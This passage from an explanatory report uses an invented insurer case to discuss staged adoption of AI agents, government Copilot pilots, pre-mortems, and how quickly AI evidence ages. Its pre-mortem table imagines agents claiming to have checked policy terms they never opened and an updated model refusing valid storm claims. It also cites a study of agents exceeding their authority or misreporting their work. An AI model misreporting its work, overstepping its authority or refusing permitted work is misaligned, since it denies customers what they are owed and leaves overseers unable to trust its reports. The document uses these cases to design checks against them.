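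Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who worked on water planning in the Netherlands, added a map of the actions that could come next. Their *dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) start from each action's *tipping point*, the conditions under which it stops meeting its objective. Suppose ten adjusters can each check 60 drafts a day with care. Checking reaches its tipping point at 600 drafts a day, and the insurer has to hire adjusters, let agents settle small claims alone, or stop adding claims. The number of drafts might reach 600 a day in month 14 if AI improves rapidly, and never if AI improves slowly. *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2021) explains that drawing the pathways lets planners see which actions leave several options open after a tipping point and which leave none.

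Bonjean Stanton and Roelich reviewed 37 infrastructure case studies that used these methods or related ones, including robust decision making. The methods produced plans that addressed many kinds of uncertainty, but they largely left out the organisations and individuals who make the decisions. This is a serious gap because staged adoption depends on someone acting when an indicator reaches its trigger.

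### Stages, signposts, triggers and exit rules

A *stage* is a period with fixed limits on what the agents may do, how many claims they handle and how much the insurer spends. During each stage, managers watch their signposts, such as the error rate. A *trigger* is an observable condition, set in advance, that starts a stated action such as scaling up, pausing or withdrawing. For example, adjusters take the work back if more than 4% of payments are wrong over four weeks.

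An *exit rule* sets out who switches the agents off, how quickly, and who does the work afterwards. Suppose agents settle 770 small claims a week and an adjuster could settle 100. The insurer then needs about eight adjusters who could take the work back. If it has moved them elsewhere, it has no exit even if it has a trigger. Even a well-staffed exit may be hard to use.

Plans also need triggers for acting on good news. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich list "seizing actions", which planners use to take advantage of opportunities, alongside actions that limit harm. A plan with only stopping rules would leave the insurer with no agreed way to expand.

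*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies set "if-then" triggers and review them every three or six months. It also recommends that they classify each use of AI partly by how far they could reverse an error. The insurer can absorb an overpaid windscreen claim, but a wrongly refused injury claim may leave someone unable to pay for treatment. The insurer could therefore let agents pay small claims long before it lets them refuse any. Xavier's framework synthesises other work, and nobody has yet tested it.

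### A staged plan for the insurer

The plan below has three stages. The figures are invented, like the rest of the case.

| | Checked drafts | Small claims | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents' role** | Draft decisions for adjusters to check | Pay claims under £500; adjusters decide any refusal | Also draft decisions on larger claims, except complex injuries |
| **Volume** | 10,000 claims of all types | 20,000 small claims, plus 1,000 checked drafts a month | Up to 180,000 claims a year |
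| **Error limit** | 2% of small-claim drafts | 2% of automatic payments | 1% of all payments |
| **Budget** | £0.4 million | £0.6 million | £9 million, in three equal releases |
| **Review** | End of month 3 | End of month 9 | Every three months |
| **Scale up if** | Errors are within the limit | Errors are within the limit and the average saving is at least £30 a claim | Errors are within the limit (release the next £3 million) |
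| **Pause if** | Adjusters miss more than 20 of 100 planted mistakes | Errors exceed 4% over four weeks | Errors exceed 2% over four weeks |
| **Leave if** | Errors still exceed the limit after one retest | The agents still miss either target after one retest | Errors exceed 5% at one review, or 2% at two in a row |

The first two stages together cost £1 million, which is the most the insurer can lose by choosing Stage in its table of four futures. That budget also has to cover any retest. If the insurer exits after the first release for wider use, it will have spent £4 million instead of £10 million.

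To measure errors, a second adjuster decides a random sample of the claims without seeing the agents' drafts. The sample has to be large, because agents that get 4% of small claims wrong still have about a 23% chance of making two or fewer errors in a sample of 100 and meeting the 2% limit. In a sample of 1,000, their chance of passing is less than one in a thousand. But agents with a true error rate of exactly 2% would fail the larger test nearly half the time, which is one reason to allow a retest.

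The £30 saving is based on the time left to recover the integration cost. Wider use starts in month 10, leaving 27 months of the three-year period and about 405,000 claims. Integration then costs £22 a claim. If 1% of payments are wrong and each error costs £600, errors add £6 a claim, bringing the total to about £28. If the insurer had started wider use on the first day, integration would have cost £17 a claim and the total would have been about £23. Delaying wider use by nine months therefore raises the saving the agents must achieve by more than £5 a claim.

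The insurer can set limits for wider use from the same figures. At an error rate of 1%, mistakes cost £6 of the £30 saving. At 2% they cost £12, and at 5% the whole £30. The insurer would then be better off without the agents, even though it has already paid for the integration.

### Measured performance, dates and model names

If the insurer had instead planned to extend the agents to all claims in month 10 regardless of results, it would expand even if 3% of payments were wrong, and lose £18 a claim to errors. If the error rate had fallen to 0.5% by month 5, the insurer would have waited five months for no reason. The staged plan also contains dates, but they only set when managers review the results. The insurer could add an early review once the agents have handled enough claims for the results to be clear.

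Triggers tied to a model's name have a different weakness, in that they don't measure performance. An insurer that had planned to scale up when it installed Claude Fable 5 would have lost its trigger within days of the launch, when Anthropic withdrew the model. A rival's model might have met the error limit, but it would not have triggered the expansion. Suppliers also change models without changing their names. A new model or version is a good reason to repeat the tests, and the decision to give the agents more work should depend on the results.

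### What government pilots found

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) set out a staged approach called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Departments would look for promising uses of AI, run quick pilots, publish the results and spread the successful ones. Purchasing controls would be stricter for larger investments, so a small pilot would need little paperwork. A central service would help pay to scale up proven pilots. Contracts would include "contemplation" clauses requiring suppliers to regularly assess and adopt newer technology.

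By January 2026 the government had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions, according to *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Minute, a meeting note-taking tool, was supporting 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities. The department set a target of regional trials by May 2026 and national scale-up in 2027 for another tool, which helps planners decide applications. It hopes to halve the time that the simplest applications take, but the published trigger for national scale-up is a date and does not depend on achieving this.

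The best-documented pilots are trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service (GDS) gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations for three months in late 2024. Near the end of the trial, which had no comparison group, users chose a range for how much time they saved each day. GDS averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes, and got 26 minutes a day (GDS's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025)).

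Three of the 12 organisations also published their own evaluations, which were less enthusiastic. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers. Staff kept a diary for a week. The evaluators counted time as lost if staff discarded Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. They found small time savings on most tasks but no evidence that these had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement.

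The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) surveyed users and non-users and adjusted for differences such as grade, job and keenness on AI. DWP (2026) estimates a saving of 19 minutes a day, but warns that licences were not allocated at random and that nobody measured staff before the trial. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random. After correcting for uneven use and survey bias, it estimated a saving of about 60 minutes a week, or 12 a day, according to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*.

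The estimates fall from 26 to 19 to 12 minutes as the designs become stricter. This is consistent with keen users overstating their savings, but the departments also do different work, and all three figures are self-reported.

A department's decision may not depend on which figure is right. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial with 30,000 people, in which the reported saving was 43 minutes a day. Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, puts the value of the deployment at roughly £120 million, or about £240 a person. If an hour of staff time is worth £20, and the money buys only one year, Copilot pays for itself at just over three minutes a day. Even HMRC's estimate is well above that. The Department for Business and Trade's finding could reverse the result, because minutes that staff save but do not turn into useful work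 are worth little to the employer. A trial that measures only reported time savings cannot show whether staff put that time to useful work.

Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* reports that HMRC went on to buy 32,000 licences and planned to have 50,000 in 2026, with 90 minutes of training required for access. *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* (Horton, 2026) reports that by April 2026 HMRC was also preparing to activate AI agents. A trial of an assistant that summarises meetings is weak evidence about agents that carry out tasks, so the agents need their own first stage.

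The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 lets federal agencies pilot high-impact AI without all the usual safeguards if the pilots are limited in size and length and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. Outside pilots, agencies must stop using high-impact systems that lack the safeguards, which is an exit trigger tied to procedure instead of results.

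### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

Three stages are a coarse way to control how much the agents decide. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* replaces stages with a sliding scale:

final decision = *α* × AI recommendation + (1 − *α*) × reference recommendation

The reference recommendation comes from the organisation's existing, validated process, and *α* runs from 0 (ignore the AI) to 1 (follow it completely). The paper's example is an investment portfolio, which can combine the two recommendations. An insurer cannot combine paying a claim with refusing it, but it could use *α* as the share of claims that agents settle without a check.

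The rule lowers *α* partly in response to a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + change in beliefs) × expected loss

Uncertainty here runs from 0, when the organisation is sure which situation it faces, to 1, when all are equally likely. Suppose the insurer is 90% sure that its agents are reliable, and scores the loss as 1 if they are and 10 if they are not. If its beliefs are stable, the measure is 0.9. If a bad audit reduces its confidence to 60%, the measure rises to 5.9. But if further audits convince the insurer that the agents are certainly unreliable, uncertainty falls to 0, and because the measure is a product that includes uncertainty, it falls to 0 too. An insurer that used only this measure as a trigger would therefore get no alarm in the worst case. The full rule also depends on expected returns and the AI's track record, so it could still cut the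 agents' authority.

The AI's stated confidence has no direct effect on *α*. In one simulation, changing only that confidence did not change the AI's authority. The insurer should likewise rely on audits rather than on how confident an agent says it is.

The paper simulated 500 investment histories for each of four kinds of AI. The average annual returns were:

| AI quality | Existing process | AI alone | Adaptive rule |
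|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The adaptive rule performs best only when the AI is fragile, but its largest regret is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the existing process and 8.1 for the AI alone. It is robust in the sense used earlier, though it gives up some return when the AI is good.

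The paper also compares the adaptive rule with five simpler ones. It scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that quickly fell back on the existing process scored higher. However, the score penalises giving AI authority when risk is high, which the adaptive rule is designed to limit. On risk-adjusted returns, the adaptive rule ranked no better on average than a simple rule based on the AI's confidence. An insurer with no statisticians to spare could reasonably keep its three stages.

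### Where staged plans fail

Managers may fail to stop a bad pilot, as Adner and Levinthal warn, but they may also fail to scale up a good one. The UK government ran into the second problem with its AI Exemplars, a portfolio of test-and-learn projects. According to GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), departments piloted AI successfully, but scaling up was slow and took a lot of resources. Teams struggled to show value early, get through procurement and prepare their data, and departments repeatedly did similar work in parallel. The government is now moving to fewer, larger projects. This should reduce duplication, but it also puts more money into each project, which makes it harder to follow Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes cheap.

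The insurer can use budgets and contracts to deal with both kinds of endless pilot. The budget for each stage should lapse at the review unless someone outside the project renews it, and the plan allows only one retest. During the small-claims stage, the insurer should also negotiate the price and terms of wider use, without committing to buy, because a successful pilot could otherwise wait a year for a contract.

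**Pilots on easy cases can understate errors.** If agents get 1% of simple claims and 8% of difficult ones wrong, and a fifth of claims are difficult, the true error rate is 2.4%, but a pilot on simple claims would show 1%. Choosing keen staff for a pilot can mislead in the same way. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency acknowledges that participants in its Copilot trial nominated themselves, and the Department for Work and Pensions left out frontline staff. Self-selection does not always change the result. At the Department for Business and Trade, volunteers and randomly chosen staff did not differ significantly in satisfaction, though only 32% of participants returned a diary.

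Random selection can remedy this. In the first stage, the insurer draws claims of every type at random, which is safe because an adjuster still decides each one. The insurer should also choose the adjusters at random and measure how long a similar group takes without drafts. In the second stage, the agents pay only small claims, but the 1,000 drafts checked each month let the insurer keep monitoring harder ones.

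A small trial can miss problems that appear when AI is used at scale. A mistake that occurs once in 5,000 claims would turn up about twice in the first stage and 36 times a year in wider use. Other problems might not occur in a small trial. Fraudsters have little reason to learn what the AI agents will pay until the agents are paying thousands of claims, and adjusters may take years to lose the skill of deciding claims from scratch.

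No trial of 10,000 claims can rule these out, so the insurer has to keep testing while it expands. Releasing the £9 million in three parts helps. The insurer could also send a random 5% of claims to adjusters without drafts for as long as the agents are in use, which would keep those adjusters in practice. If suspicious claims increased among those the agents handle but not among the 5%, that would be an early warning. The insurer should track repeated mistakes as well as the error rate, since one misreading of a policy clause could affect thousands of customers.

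Managers may ignore a trigger that fires too often. Suppose the insurer audits 100 small claims a week and pauses whenever more than 4% are wrong. Even if the true error rate is an acceptable 2%, it would pause in about 5% of weeks, or slightly more than once in six months. After a couple of false alarms, managers would have a good excuse to ignore a real one. If the insurer pools four weeks of audits, as the plan does, the chance of a false alarm falls below 1% per four-week period. If the true rate rose to 6%, the pooled audit would still catch it about 94% of the time, but up to a month later.

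Managers can also ignore an accurate trigger because a pause would embarrass them or make them miss a target. The insurer can make the pause automatic, so that claims go back to adjusters unless someone overrides it. Anyone who wants an override should have to give the board written reasons, and the override should expire after two weeks. No one should be able to approve an override for their own project.

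## Pre-mortems and narrative judgement

The insurer can set triggers only for problems somebody has thought of, and it can calculate results only for futures somebody has listed. If the probabilities of Slow, Steady, Fast and Withdrawn add up to 100%, any future missing from the table has a probability of zero. The insurer could add a column called Something Else and give it a 10% chance, but nobody could estimate what Commit, Stage or Wait would yield in it. Advocates of structured judgement therefore think managers gain more from examining what their plan relies on than from refining the probabilities.

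### Asking what is going on

Kay and King accept that data about similar past situations can help with a decision, but they don't think the data can settle it. According to BCG Henderson Institute's *Radical Uncertainty with John Kay*, Kay advises businesses to develop a *reference narrative* and challenge it to find out what is going on. Blueprint's *Revisiting subjective probabilities* explains the term as a story about how people got to where they are and what they can realistically expect next. People write the story down, share it and revise it as they learn.

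Asking what is going on could change how the insurer sees the problem. Suppose its managers want AI agents so that customers get paid sooner. They follow twenty recent claims from start to finish and find that the average claim takes 21 days. An adjuster spends three hours of that time reading and deciding, and most of the rest is spent waiting for repair estimates and medical reports. Agents might still save money, but they would hardly speed up payment, and the managers could not have learned this from a forecast of AI progress.

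Their reference narrative might then be that customers stay because the insurer handles difficult claims with care, that agents will read the routine files, and that adjusters will use the hours this frees for injury claims. The finance director points out that this contradicts the budget, which already counts those hours as a cut in staff. The head of claims raises a risk that is missing from the managers' table. Adjusters learn to judge injuries by handling simple claims for years, and agents would take those claims away.

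### Why forecasters still want odds

A persuasive story can be wrong, and it can be hard to hold its author to a definite prediction. If the head of claims says that agents "may well struggle" with injury claims, nothing that happens later will prove the statement false. A forecast of a 70% chance that they miss the error limit, however, can be scored. Its Brier score is 0.09 if they miss the limit and 0.49 if they meet it (lower is better). After a few dozen such forecasts, colleagues would know how far to trust the head of claims.

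Numerical forecasts also let an organisation find a bias that its forecasters share. *Forecasting Social Science* covers 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results to compare. Forecasters overestimated the treatments' effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well. An insurer that found this pattern among its managers could keep using their forecasts and adjust them downward, a correction it could not make to a narrative.

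Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, advisers gave President Obama probabilities from about 30% to 95% that bin Laden was there, and Obama called it fifty-fifty. Kay and King sympathise with a president who had to act without knowing and found the odds unhelpful. (In *John Kay and Mervyn King*, a review of their book, Cassam (2021) recommends reading Obama's own account alongside theirs.) Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner had argued earlier, in *Superforecasting* (2015), that Obama should have combined the estimates instead of dismissing them.

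The forecasters have the stronger argument in the bin Laden case, because he either was in the compound or was not. Answers to "Will agents change what our adjusters are good at?" are harder to score, because someone would first have to make the question measurable and might lose the important part in doing so. The insurer can still put odds on the measurable parts of its narrative, such as whether adjusters will spend more time on injury claims by month six.

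### The pre-mortem step by step

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the *pre-mortem*, in which a team assumes, before carrying out a plan, that the plan has failed and explains why. The steps below combine *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) with *The Pre-Mortem*, a short National Weather Service guide based on Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*.

1. **Present the plan.** Everyone needs to know it before the session, which takes about an hour.
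2. **Declare that it has failed.** The leader announces a complete and embarrassing disaster, but does not say what caused it.
3. **Write reasons alone.** Each person has three minutes to list every cause they can think of, including those they would normally think it impolitic to mention.
4. **Share them in turn.** Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and the group keeps going round until the lists run out.
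5. **Rank them.** The team picks the two or three reasons that worry it most.
6. **Change the plan.** The team deals with those reasons first, arranges another meeting for the rest, and takes the list out again every three or four months.

According to McKinsey Quarterly, teams are usually at their most harmonious when a project starts, so anyone who raises a problem can seem disloyal, even when a leader has asked what might go wrong. In a pre-mortem, finding a flaw is a way to make a good contribution. McDermott (2023) recalls attending one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate and feeling pressure to prove they belonged by saying something insightful, which in a pre-mortem means identifying a flaw.

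Klein describes a project to give military planners new algorithms for air campaigns. A team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting said in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein invented the method and chose this example, so it may not be typical.

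Practitioners disagree about when to hold the pre-mortem. Koller and Lovallo place it after the decision to go ahead, so that people concentrate on reducing risks. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* describes it as a meeting just before the final commitment. The insurer has not yet chosen between Commit, Stage and Wait, so it needs the earlier session, even though opponents of the plan may use that session to argue their case.

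### What the experiments measured

Many people cite a 30% improvement as a benefit of the pre-mortem. Klein's article reports that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for outcomes by 30%. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, the researchers found only that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen, and they did not assess the quality of those reasons. An insurer that would otherwise list ten causes could therefore expect thirteen, but the extra three might not be any good. The stronger claim still appears in *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of health clinics that cites the 1989 paper for a 30% gain in accuracy.

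In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins assigned 178 university students to five experimental conditions and asked them to evaluate a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that the pre-mortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. After students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with, which this design could not establish.

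The fall in confidence may also come merely from imagining failure. Psychologists have often found that people who explain an imagined outcome come to think it more likely, whatever the outcome is. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students read a plan for making everyone at a university change their email password after a security breach. Students who explained an imagined failure of the plan lost more confidence in it than those who explained an imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem either alone or in a group. Their confidence did not differ significantly, but a study that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

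Better evidence that the reasons themselves improve comes from *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation comparing the pre-mortem with brainstorming. As Collins describes the experiment, 101 programme managers and engineers were randomly assigned to teams of four to six and given 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so a panel of senior academics could compare the teams' risks with what had gone wrong. The panel did not know which technique each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that the panel judged both creative and plausible, and more of the surprises from the real project. This is the closest test to the insurer's situation, but it involved only about 20 teams and one scenario.

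Other studies give less reason to expect that people will act on what they find in a pre-mortem. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it led people to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck, and did not affect whether they acted to improve their results. These were individuals pursuing their own goals, and a team with a shared plan might behave differently.

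*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams during a year-long project. The teams found an average of 17.8 possible reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many of the reasons involved games being too complex, but few teams simplified theirs. The study had no comparison group, so some teams might have changed their games even less without the exercise.

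The number of reasons a leader asks for may also affect how likely failure seems. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or twelve thoughts about succeeding or failing in an exam, and found that the effect of listing them depended on how easily they came to mind. A manager who struggles to find a twelfth cause of failure might conclude that failure is unlikely. Having people write freely for three minutes avoids setting a quota.

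### The insurer imagines two failures

A pre-mortem on adoption alone would push the insurer towards caution. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run pre-mortems in government, warn that participants can use them to water down a plan, and that a very low-risk plan may have little upside. To counter this, Farnam Street recommends having a second group explain why the plan succeeded. *Pre mortem identifying opportunities and risks* (2018) describes how a UK digital health team tried this, and suggests that people swap groups partway through. But a story about adoption succeeding does not test the alternative, so the insurer asks its second group to explain why holding back failed.

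Eight people take part, four in each group, and they swap after the first round. It is now three years later. Their main causes are:

| The insurer adopted AI and regretted it | The insurer held back and regretted it |
|---|---|
| The supplier updated its model under the same name, and the new version began refusing valid storm claims | Adjusters pasted claim files into their own chatbots, with no checks or records |
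| By the second year, adjusters were approving drafts without reading them | The insurer had no test claims ready, so it needed nine months to compare suppliers once it decided to buy |
| A cheap general-purpose agent could do the same work with no integration, which made the £9 million system obsolete | Experienced adjusters retired, leaving few people who could judge an agent's work |
| Agents reported checking policy terms that they had never opened | Rivals cut their premiums, and the customers who made the fewest claims left first |

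The group then turns two of these causes into changes to its staged plan.

Adjusters may stop checking the agents' drafts carefully once the work is familiar. The plan pauses if they miss more than 20 of 100 planted mistakes, but only in the first three months. During wider use, it pauses only if more than 2% of all payments are wrong. Suppose that 5% of the agents' drafts on larger claims contain a mistake. If adjusters catch 80% of these, 1% of payments on those claims are wrong. If they catch only 60%, 2% are wrong. The insurer therefore decides to keep planting 100 mistakes every three months, with the same limit of 20, so that it can act while wrong payments on larger claims are still near 1%.

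**A model update that changes decisions.** Before each new version of the model handles a live claim, the insurer will run it on the set of 2,000 past claims that the insurer could build during its pilot. It will compare the results by type of claim, because an overall error rate can hide a rise in errors on one type. Suppose 100 of the test claims involve storm damage. The old version gets 40 of the 2,000 wrong, including two storm claims. The new version gets 36 wrong, but 12 of them are storm claims. Overall errors have fallen from 2% to 1.8%, while errors on storm claims have risen from 2% to 12%. The contract must let the insurer keep the old version until the new one passes.

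The test claims would also address one of the causes listed on the other side of the table. Even if the insurer chooses Wait, it could assemble the claims this year and then compare suppliers in weeks instead of months. Waiting would no longer be free, but the insurer would be better prepared to buy.

### What the team cannot imagine or will not say

A pre-mortem lists possible causes of failure without weighing them, and people may vote for the ones they can picture most easily. Suppose refused storm claims have a 60% chance of costing £0.5 million, and an obsolete system has a 30% chance of costing £6 million. The expected losses are £0.3 million and £1.8 million, but a team that remembers last winter's storms might rank the refused claims higher. After the vote, each member could privately estimate the chance and cost of the top few causes, and forecasters could then check those estimates.

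The team is also limited by what its members know. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 types of failure drawn from users' posts on Reddit, including agents that exceed their authority or misreport what they did. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users often failed to recall the range of failures without prompting, but descriptions of specific failures helped them remember. Users also thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. The insurer could hand out such a list after the three minutes of writing, to add to people's own ideas without replacing them.

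The strongest case for the pre-mortem under radical uncertainty is that a team can sometimes prepare for an effect without foreseeing its cause. Everyone will miss some causes, and in 2024 they would probably have missed the government's order against Anthropic. But a team that had written only "the model disappears" could have arranged a second supplier and kept enough adjusters to take back the work, and those precautions would have helped whatever the cause.

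An insurer that wants a language model's help with the list would do better to run it several times on the same plan and compare the answers, much as it compares lists that people have written alone. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name in advance the questions their own forecasts would depend on, for 59 basketball games and 15 other events. One of the prompts was a pre-mortem. The study compared repeated forecasts of the same event to find where they disagreed, and the models' predictions matched those disagreements less often than a random shuffle did. Most of the models were small, and the study did not test whether they could spot causes of failed projects.

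Junior staff may hold back in front of senior colleagues even when they write alone, because they know they will have to read their reasons aloud. An adjuster may not mention that a director has already promised the board job cuts. Koller and Lovallo advise that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session. The insurer could go further and have an outsider read out unsigned cards, but people would then get no credit for spotting a weakness, and Klein counts that credit among the benefits.

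Fear of leaks can have a similar effect. Miller and Rosenblum held their sessions quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. An insurer needs a written list of the causes to build triggers, but it can leave out the names.

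## How long evidence about AI stays usable

The insurer also has to decide how much to spend on evidence before it chooses a plan, and the approaches differ on this. An insurer maximising expected value would pay for a study whenever the improvement in its choice was worth more than the study cost. On the real-options view, a pilot is one way to buy evidence. Advocates of robust decision making would spend more on a plan that works in many futures and less on finding out which future will arrive. People who rely on narrative judgement expect to learn more from experienced adjusters than from test scores. Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly evidence goes out of date. A £500,000 study of AI agents could be well worth the money if its findings hold for three years, but not if the next model overturns them.

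### What an old study is worth

If we again consider only the Slow and Fast futures, and give each a 50% chance, the insurer would choose Stage without further evidence, which is worth £3.5 million. But it could first commission a study of how AI is progressing on work like its own. The study would point to either Slow or Fast, with a 90% chance of being right whichever future is coming.

If the study points to Fast, the probability of Fast rises to 90% and Commit is worth £10.2 million. If it points to Slow, the probability falls to 10% and Wait is the best plan, at £0.4 million. Both results are equally likely, so

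expected value with the study = ½ × 10.2 + ½ × 0.4 = £5.3 million

The insurer should therefore pay up to £1.8 million for the study. If the study were right only 60% of the time, the insurer would choose Commit after one result (expected value £4.8 million) and Stage after the other (£2.6 million). The insurer's overall expected value would be £3.7 million, so the study would be worth only £0.2 million.

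| Study is right | Plan if it points to Fast | Plan if it points to Slow | Expected value, £ million | Worth of study, £ million |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | Commit | Wait | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | Commit | Wait | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 80% | Commit | Stage or Wait | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 70% | Commit | Stage | 4.15 | 0.65 |
| 60% | Commit | Stage | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| 55% | Stage | Stage | 3.5 | 0 |

Below about 56%, the study is worthless because the insurer would choose Stage whatever the result.

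Suppose each new generation of models has a 25% chance of making the study irrelevant, and an irrelevant study is no better than a coin toss. A study that starts out 90% reliable is then 80% reliable after one generation, 73% after two and 67% after three. Its value falls from £1.8 million to £1.1 million, then £0.8 million, then £0.5 million. The 25% is invented, and the insurer would have to guess the real figure.

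The insurer loses more if it does not notice that the study has aged. If the study's reliability has fallen to 60% but the insurer still assumes 90%, it will choose Wait instead of Stage when the study points to Slow. Its expected value is then £3.2 million, less than the £3.5 million it would get by ignoring the study.

Ageing probably also makes a study more likely to underrate AI than to overrate it, because new models are usually more capable than old ones. Suppose an old study points to Slow in 90% of cases where Slow is coming, but points to Fast in only 30% of cases where Fast is coming. It is still right 60% of the time. If it points to Fast, the probability of Fast is 75%, which is enough to justify Commit. If it points to Slow, the probability of Fast is still 44%, and the insurer should choose Stage, as it would have done without the study. A report that agents could read old policy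 wordings in 2025 is therefore better evidence today than a report that they could not. The insurer should still check the current model, since an update can make a model worse at some types of claim.

### How old the published evidence is

Several audits have measured the age of the models in published research. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that tested general-purpose language models. For each publication, it counted the days from the release of the newest clearly identified model to the publication's first appearance online. The median was 246 days in 2023, 482 in 2024, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026. Among the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release, up from 69% in 2023.

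Some of the rise since 2023 was inevitable, because few of these models had existed long enough by then to be old. Gabashvili also found most of the early publications through existing reviews and most of the later ones through new searches. But from 2025 to 2026, the median age fell slightly while the share of publications with an outdated model rose from 92% to 97%, so age in days may not reflect how much the technology has changed.

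Faster peer review would help only a little. In the 545 journal articles for which Gabashvili had usable submission dates, the newest model was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Of the articles published after a successor model's release, 80.6% had also been submitted after it. Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal, still covered models with a median age of 218 days.

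*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far behind the tested models were in capability rather than in days. The study used a language model to find, among 112,303 records, 18,574 papers that tested named models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It scored the models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing, which is about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag behind the best available model was growing by about 4 points a year.

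The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave a testing date, so for most papers they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This gap may be smaller because researchers who report dates choose newer models, or because the 180-day assumption exaggerates the gap in the other papers.

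Besides using old models, researchers may test the cheaper of two models released together, or leave out tools that a business would use. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, but only 21.2% of the full papers on such models stated whether the researchers had turned this on. Readers often cannot see these limits from the abstract, because an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A claims director who reads that "AI cannot interpret medical reports" may be reading about a cheap model from two years ago, tested without document search.

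The most rigorous studies may describe the oldest models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research. Among the 5,775 that named a model, the average time from the newest named model's release to publication grew from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in mid-2026. Researchers switched to newer models, but this offset only 56% of the increase that would otherwise have occurred.

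The median randomised trial in that collection tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. The difference came mainly from trials of discontinued model families, which made up 62% of the randomised trials. Among studies of families that were still receiving updates, trials and other designs had similar lags. This suggests that the time trials take is not the main reason for the difference, and that researchers could run rigorous trials on newer models if they chose to, but the evidence is tentative because only 22 trials involved a current family. Half of the randomised trials that named a model did not specify the version well enough for a reader to identify it.

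Evidence may now be ageing faster than when most of these papers were written. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, a 531-day-old model is as far behind as a 743-day-old model used to be. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

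### METR's developer experiments

METR's research on software developers shows how a careful result can go out of date and be hard to replace. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. Most tasks would take an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, and the confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 2% to 39% longer.

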